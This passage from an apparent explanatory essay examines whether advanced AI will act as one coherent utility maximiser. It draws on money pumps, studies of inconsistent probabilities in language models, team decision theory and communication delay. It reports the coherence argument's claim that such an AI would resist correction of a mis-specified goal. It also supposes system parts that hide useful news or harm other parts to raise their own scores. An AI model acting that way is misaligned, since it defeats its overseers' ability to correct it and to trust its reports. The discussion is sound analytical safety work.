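These reports show that developers encounter the problem outside staged tests, but they don't show how often. Some of the 36 may be programming errors that would have occurred however quickly the agents exchanged messages. The survey could also miss many faults, because people don't report faults they haven't noticed, and in the test-copy case both agents said all was well.

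### Different answers from the same evidence

Some conflicts between copies of a model don't come from old information. The models that Andrews and Sarkar tested gave probabilities that a bettor could exploit for a guaranteed profit, although every session had the same evidence about the stock. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, mostly repeated the same incompatible probabilities instead of varying at random. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it every question five times, it gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, and averaging its answers reduced the guaranteed profit only slightly.

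Irrelevant remarks made the conflicts worse. The guaranteed profit rose when the person asking mentioned that they'd had coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. But when the model answered all 14 questions about a stock in one session, the profit fell almost to zero.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar pattern with questions about politics, technology and other subjects. It tested three models on 30 groups of related questions. In some groups, one event was a special case of another and so could not be more likely than it. When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, they broke the rule being tested more than half the time in almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered a group's questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the groups and Gemma 4 in one group out of 30.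 The paper concludes that these models can apply the rules of probability, but that nothing keeps their answers consistent from one conversation to the next.

One possible cause is that a model learns from people who disagree. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, illustrates this with a model trained on the work of two authors who have written equal amounts. One always asserts a statement and the other always denies it, and their styles differ. Suppose 60% of the first author's texts are formal, compared with 40% of the second's. A model that has learned to predict these texts perfectly will give the statement the following probability when the question is formal:

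P(first author | formal) = (1/2 × 0.6) / (1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.4) = 0.6

The same calculation gives 0.4 when the question is informal. A bettor can buy a $1 bet on the statement for 40 cents by asking informally and sell one for 60 cents by asking formally, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents. The wording was good evidence about which author was writing, but a user's wording is no evidence about whether the statement is true. Inconsistent answers could therefore arise from training that worked perfectly, though the example doesn't show that this happened in the models Andrews and Sarkar tested.

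Inconsistent answers complicate the test of sharing information and offering the trades again, because the parts learn each other's decisions as well as the evidence. If two sessions of a model see each other's answers, they may make them consistent, as the models did within one conversation. The loss would then disappear even though neither session's information was old. To find out whether old information caused the loss, the tester should share the evidence but not the answers.

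Suppose two sessions each price a bet that pays $1 if a flight leaves on time. One has the airline's page from nine o'clock and prices the bet at 80 cents. The other has the page from ten o'clock, after the airline announced a problem, and prices it at 30 cents. The tester then repeats each request, with its original wording, in several new sessions that all have the ten o'clock page. If the new prices average 34 cents for the first request and 30 cents for the second, the old page accounted for 46 cents of the original 50-cent difference. The other 4 cents remain when the evidence is the same, so they must come from something else, such as the wording of the requests.

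Repeating one question isn't enough, because GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the same answer every time and was still inconsistent. The tester also needs to ask related questions, such as how likely the flight is to leave late and how likely it is to leave more than an hour late. If the new sessions all have the same page and their answers still allow a guaranteed profit, that profit doesn't depend on any session having old information.

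### Whether an outsider has profited repeatedly

None of the studies cited here reports an experiment in which an outsider repeatedly took money from agents with shared goals by exploiting their outdated information. Liu and colleagues counted wrong answers, and Lyu and colleagues counted faulty results. Andrews and Sarkar calculated profits, but these are hypothetical because nobody could trade at the models' prices. The ticket test comes closest, since a dishonest seller could profit from the agents' mistake, but Jiang and colleagues recorded only whether the agents made it, not how much a seller could have taken.

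A website could turn the ticket test into something like a money pump. Suppose the ticket is worth exactly $600 to the user, and the agent may buy or sell at that value. The agent sees a price of $500 and clicks to buy, but by then the price is $700. The website then offers to buy the ticket back for $600, and the agent accepts. The user now has no ticket and $100 less than before, and the website can show a price of $500 again and repeat the process.

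The agent would not have agreed to $700 if it had seen the new price, so the purchase is more like a trade against the market maker's old quote than a step in an ordinary money pump. The website's profit also depends on when it raises the price, which it does only while the agent is deciding. Checking the price just before each click would stop the scheme without changing what the user wants.

Even without that check, the agent might not fall for the trick twice. Its context would include the $700 receipt, so the model could detect that it had paid more than planned. But if the user's software opened a new session for every purchase, the next session's context would not include the receipt. GLM 5.2 also failed to reread files after some of the alerts, which suggests that a warning in the context may not be enough.

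An experiment could settle this by giving several copies of a model one account, the same instructions and price reports of different ages. An outsider would then trade with them for many rounds, knowing only the prices they quoted. The experimenters would need to repeat the trades in separate sessions, with every copy using the latest report, to measure how much of the outsider's profit came from inconsistent answers. They could also compare copies that keep a record of past trades with copies that start afresh each time, to see whether the record makes them stop trading with the outsider.

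## The claim that advanced AI will act as a single coherent agent

It is easy to catch today's language-model agents acting on old information. Some researchers expect far more capable systems to leave no such openings, and they have used money pumps to argue for this. Their coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximised the expected value of one utility function will sometimes lose things it values and get nothing in return.
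2. A sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such losses.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI will therefore act as if it maximised the expected value of one utility function.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving systems of almost any design would come to represent their goals as utility functions and protect those functions from change. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear unless designers counteract them. The argument matters to people who worry about AI because such a system would resist correction if its designers had got the goal slightly wrong.

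Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the losses with a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy even if no trader exploits them. Omohundro also argues that an advanced AI would avoid such waste. Business rivals profit from an agent's irrational choices, which pushes the agent to correct them, and natural selection puts similar pressure on species. But these pressures affect only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for all its weaknesses in advance, and it has a reason to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

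Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives an example with no opponent. Robert runs a hospital and wants to save as many lives as he can with $100 million. If he pays $1 million to save one life and turns down a chance to save another for $100,000, he could save more people by moving the money. To do as well as possible, he must make choices that roughly fit a single price per life, even if he would hate to name one. A utility function extends this idea to everything an agent wants. Yudkowsky adds that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he thinks a powerful AI may still look coherent to us because we wouldn't be clever enough to spot its mistakes.

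Thornley rejects the first premise because an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid these losses by following his policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Another objection is that the conclusion is true but we learn little from it.

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch on the floor. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action the robot might take next:

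U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every step, the highest score any behaviour could get. It therefore maximises expected utility perfectly, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense and is no danger to anyone. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

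We could likewise describe the coffee firm as maximizing utility by giving it a utility function that assigns 1 to selling a sack for $225 and buying it back for $275, and 0 to anything else. We count the $50 as a loss only because we assume that the firm wants money. Similarly, Robert's choices had to fit a single price only because he wanted to save lives. The coherence argument therefore also needs the premise that an advanced AI will care about results such as money or lives saved.

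One reason to accept that premise is that developers often train AI systems by scoring the results of their actions, and a system that repeatedly returns to where it started will score worse than one that finishes the task. Shah himself thinks people are likely to build systems with goals. But this is a prediction about what developers will do, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

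Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah has shown only what is logically possible. A coherence argument can be informative without ruling anything out, as long as it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also argues that we can't tell whether an agent is coherent just by watching it, because its behaviour may conflict with its internal preferences.

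In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. The program may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. If it instead wanted the user to have money and a good membership, but weighed the two differently each time, it has a reason to change. Grace thinks it will probably end up with a more consistent version of what it wanted before, and is unlikely to start wanting odd sequences of purchases. It will also waste less, and so pursue its goals more effectively.

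Two copies of the program could make these purchases even with identical preferences. One buys the upgrade because the user has just asked for morning classes. The other hasn't received that request, so it takes the evening discount. Making their preferences more consistent wouldn't prevent this, because the copies already share them.

Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off. We could add a third couple who both want to climb the mountain and are waiting to hear whether the road is open. They also have a reason to change something, but they need to phone and find out about the road.

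The strength of the pressure toward coherence is unknown, and it could be so weak that it often makes no difference. Grace points out that humans still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions that an agent would have to meet before the risk of a loss led it to change itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely loss must be big enough to deserve attention, and the agent must treat it as a reason to become more coherent.

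The coffee firm could meet all these conditions and still keep its preferences as they are. Omohundro says that a conflict between local rationalities often causes global irrationality, and the firm's two branches fit that description. Their loss gives the firm a reason to improve its telephone line, or to stop the branches trading with anyone who may have seen both prices, but no reason to change what it wants.

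### Losses that a spread-out system can avoid

A system can be inconsistent even if each of its parts is consistent. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2024) compares the coherence of agents with that of caches, which store answers a program has already worked out. His example is a program that calculates the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A cache of these numbers is coherent if its entries fit that rule. Suppose the starting numbers are changed to 2 and 2, so that an updated cache contains 2, 2, 4, 6, 10, 16. Each cache is coherent, but if a program reads 3 and 5 from the old one and 16 from the new one, those three numbers break the rule, because 3 and 5 add up to 8.

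This is a fault only if the system could have done better. Suppose Robert's hospital has two sites, in Madrid and Wellington, and $2 million to spend each day. Every project costs $1 million. Each morning, one site has a project that would save ten lives and another that would save eight, while the other site has one that would save two lives and another that would save one. Each site is equally likely to have the better projects. The projects are available only until noon, and the sites can't exchange messages or money before then, so Robert must divide the money the night before.

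| Money sent overnight | Lives saved if Madrid has the good projects | Lives saved if Wellington has them | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million to Madrid | 18 | 3 | 10.5 |
| $2 million to Wellington | 3 | 18 | 10.5 |
| $1 million to each | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The best plan is to send $1 million to each site. One site will then pay $500,000 per life while the other turns down chances to save lives at $125,000 each. No single price per life fits both choices, and the hospital saves six fewer lives every day than the 18 it would save if Robert could see both lists. It seems to be doing badly by Yudkowsky's test, but to save all 18, Robert would need to know at night what the sites will learn in the morning.

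*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* calls a strategy dominated if some other strategy does strictly better. For a system spread over distance, the comparison should include only strategies the system could carry out with the information each part would have at the time. If the sites could communicate and move money before noon, the same spending would be a serious mistake, because it would lose six lives a day.

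Better equipment can shorten a communication delay but can't remove it. Madrid and Wellington are about 20,000 kilometres apart over the Earth's surface. Light would cover that distance in about 67 milliseconds in a vacuum and about 100 milliseconds in optical fibre, and real cables don't follow the shortest route. A processor in Madrid running at 3 billion cycles a second would complete about 200 million cycles before even the fastest possible signal from Wellington could arrive. A faster processor would complete even more cycles in the same time.

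For present-day agents such as those Jiang and colleagues tested, the distance between parts is a smaller problem than the seconds the agents spend choosing each step. Distance would affect a system that thought much faster more, because its parts could make many decisions while a message travelled between them.

### Finding the best joint policy

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the mathematics of team decision theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Let s be the state of the world and y_i(s) be what team member i observes in that state. A rule d_i tells the member what to do for each observation, and u is the team's utility, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions. The best joint policy is the set of rules that maximises:

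Σ P(s) × u(s, d_1(y_1(s)), …, d_n(y_n(s)))

The team has one probability distribution over all possible states and one utility function, as the coherence argument predicts. Delay limits what each part can observe, so at noon Madrid's information from Wellington is at least 67 milliseconds old. A distributed system can therefore maximise expected utility even when no part has all of the system's information.

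Checking the parts one at a time may not be enough. Suppose Madrid and Wellington can each use an old or a new message format. The system gains 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. If both use the old format, neither can improve the result by switching alone, but they would double the gain by switching together.

Radner proved in 1962 that teams can't get stuck like this if the gain is a smooth, concave function of their actions and some technical conditions hold. Concave means that a compromise between two sets of actions yields at least the average of their gains. The message formats don't meet this condition because the parts can't choose a format halfway between two others.

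Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that the best policy can be surprising even with only two parts and one number. In a version of his problem that researchers often use, the number is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Madrid sees the number exactly and can change it. Wellington then sees the new number plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and has to estimate the new number. The system's total penalty is 0.04 times the square of Madrid's change, plus the square of the difference between Wellington's estimate and the new number.

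If a single controller remembered everything, its best solution to a problem of this type would be to multiply its observations by fixed amounts, which is called a linear rule. With two parts, the best linear rules give an average penalty of 0.96. In Witsenhausen's solution, Madrid changes every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. Wellington can then almost always tell whether the number is 5 or −5, so the average penalty falls to about 0.40. Later computer searches reduced it to about 0.17.

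Madrid spends resources to change the number because the change makes Wellington's reading easier to interpret. Somebody who watched only Madrid would see it spend those resources and get nothing back. Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values, but here the system gets the benefit in Wellington.

Such policies can also be very hard to find. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied teams whose members act over several steps and each see only part of what is happening. They proved in 2002 that the worst-case time needed to find the best policy grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, even with two members. The number of possible policies also grows quickly. Suppose a part chooses between two actions at every step and receives one of two signals between steps. Over five steps, its policy must specify an action for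 each of 31 possible histories, so there are 2^31, or about 2 billion, policies. Two such parts have about 4.6 billion billion joint policies.

Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Finding the best joint policy for a large team may well take too many, even for a system far more capable than we are. It can still use a good policy it has found. But avoiding every loss that some possible policy would have avoided is a much higher standard than refusing to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began.

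### Acting at once or waiting

Suppose an AI system trades two contracts, A and B, for one account from both cities. When Madrid receives an offer to swap one contract for the other, it can accept at once or check with Wellington first. Accepting at once is worth $1 more on average, because some offers disappear before the answer comes back. But with probability q, Wellington has news that makes the swap a mistake, and undoing it costs the system $100. The advantage of accepting at once, in dollars, is therefore:

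1 − 100q

Like the bank's server in Sydney, Madrid should act on the information it has if q is below 1%. At q = 0.001, accepting at once earns the system 90 cents more per offer, on average, than always waiting, or $900,000 more over a million offers.

It also makes about 1,000 mistakes. In each, Madrid might swap A for B just before Wellington, which has newer information, swaps B for A. Someone who saw only those trades might conclude that the system had cyclic preferences, because it repeatedly paid to get back to where it started. Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to look coherent to us even where it wasn't. Delay can instead make a system look incoherent while it follows the best policy available.

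The times of the trades would help an observer tell the difference. If delay is the cause, the reversals should involve trades made before a message could have passed between the cities. If the system still swaps A for B and back again when the trades are an hour apart and there has been no news, delay doesn't explain it.

An opponent can make q larger by arranging trades in both cities in advance, as the couple did with their simultaneous withdrawals, so he doesn't need to send signals faster than light. Suppose 9,000 of the million offers come from him, and accepting any of them immediately is a mistake. Each mistake costs the system a net $99, or $891,000 in total. On the other 991,000 offers, the system gains an average of 90 cents each, or $891,900. Acting quickly then earns it only $900 more than waiting. If the opponent sends 10,000 of the million offers, acting quickly leaves the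 system $99,000 worse off than waiting, so it should wait.

A system that knows how often it gets such offers can therefore limit its losses. An opponent can take almost everything the system gains by acting quickly, but if he takes more than that, the system should start to wait. An agent that keeps acting on cyclic preferences has no such limit on its losses.

The system has to notice the change, but this needn't take long. In 10,000 offers it would expect about 10 mistakes if q were 0.001 and about 200 if q were 0.02. By the time it had seen 200 mistakes, it would have lost $10,000 compared with waiting. It could do even better by learning to recognise the opponent's offers and waiting only when it received one.

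### One agent or many

The trading example is consistent with two views of large AI systems. On one view, delay affects only what the parts know, so any pressure towards a single utility function remains. The team in Madrid and Wellington shares one goal however long its messages take. If the parts had conflicting goals, they would waste resources in Grace's sense, and the system or its makers would have a reason to remove the conflict.

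Developers could also add to this pressure deliberately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training AI models to be internally consistent, using tests based on Dutch books and on the choices the models make. One test comes from Afriat's theorem, which states that an agent's choices of what to buy on a limited budget at various prices fit some utility function exactly when they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. *Revealed Rationality* doesn't treat consistency as sufficient, since a model's probabilities and utilities could be consistent and still terrible.

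In a simple violation, two buyers shop for one kitchen with $10 each. At the north shop, apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and the buyer gets two apples and four bananas. At the south shop, apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and the buyer gets four apples and two bananas. If each had bought the other's fruit instead, each would have spent $8, so the kitchen paid $20 for fruit it could have bought for $16.

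The buyers may still have the same goal. Perhaps the northern buyer heard that the kitchen was short of bananas, and the southern buyer heard that it was short of apples. If they could have phoned each other, they would learn something useful from a training penalty for the wasted $4. Otherwise, they might learn to ignore what they had heard, which was the worse plan for Ada and Baz too. A consistency test for a distributed system has to account for what each part knew when it chose.

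On the other view, it is more useful to describe a large system as many agents. One reason is that a single utility function may be the wrong model even for one part. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* considers a theory on which values are context-dependent influences that rewards strengthen or weaken. It argues that if that theory is right, maximising one utility function in every context is an unnatural form for a mind to take. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* isn't about distance, but if the theory is right, parts of a distributed system that learn separately from different rewards could develop different values, even if they began as identical copies.

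Developers may also have practical reasons to give parts different goals. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts whose daily results vary independently, each with a standard deviation of $10. The system's daily total then has a standard deviation of 10 × √1,000, or about $316. If a change in one part's behaviour raises its average daily result by $1, that improvement is as large as the random error in the part's average after about 100 days. It takes about 100,000 days for the improvement to be as large as the random error in the average of the system's total.

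Training each part on its own results is therefore much quicker. But it gives each part the coffee manager's incentive to gain by harming another part. Developers can subtract that harm from the score of the part that caused it, but only if they know about it.

The two views lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If the parts share one goal | If the parts have goals of their own |
| --- | --- | --- |
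| Developers install a faster link | Reversals become rarer | Conflicts over goals remain |
| A part has news that would help the system but lower its own score | It shares the news | It may hide the news |
| A part can gain $10 by costing another part $50 | It refuses if it knows about the cost | It may accept |
| Two parts exchange places and information | Each acts much as the other did | Each may keep pursuing its old goal |

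A system can also be somewhere between these extremes. Its parts might share a goal in the situations their developers tested but pursue different goals in others. The coherence argument doesn't settle which of these systems developers will build. A system can maximise expected utility despite delay if its parts share a goal, but the argument doesn't show that they will.

Andrews and Sarkar found that today's language models give conflicting answers that delay can't explain. But this is only weak evidence that a large system is many agents, because separate sessions of a model may want the same thing and calculate badly. The evidence would be stronger if a part understood how its information could help the others and could send it quickly, but withheld it to protect its own score.
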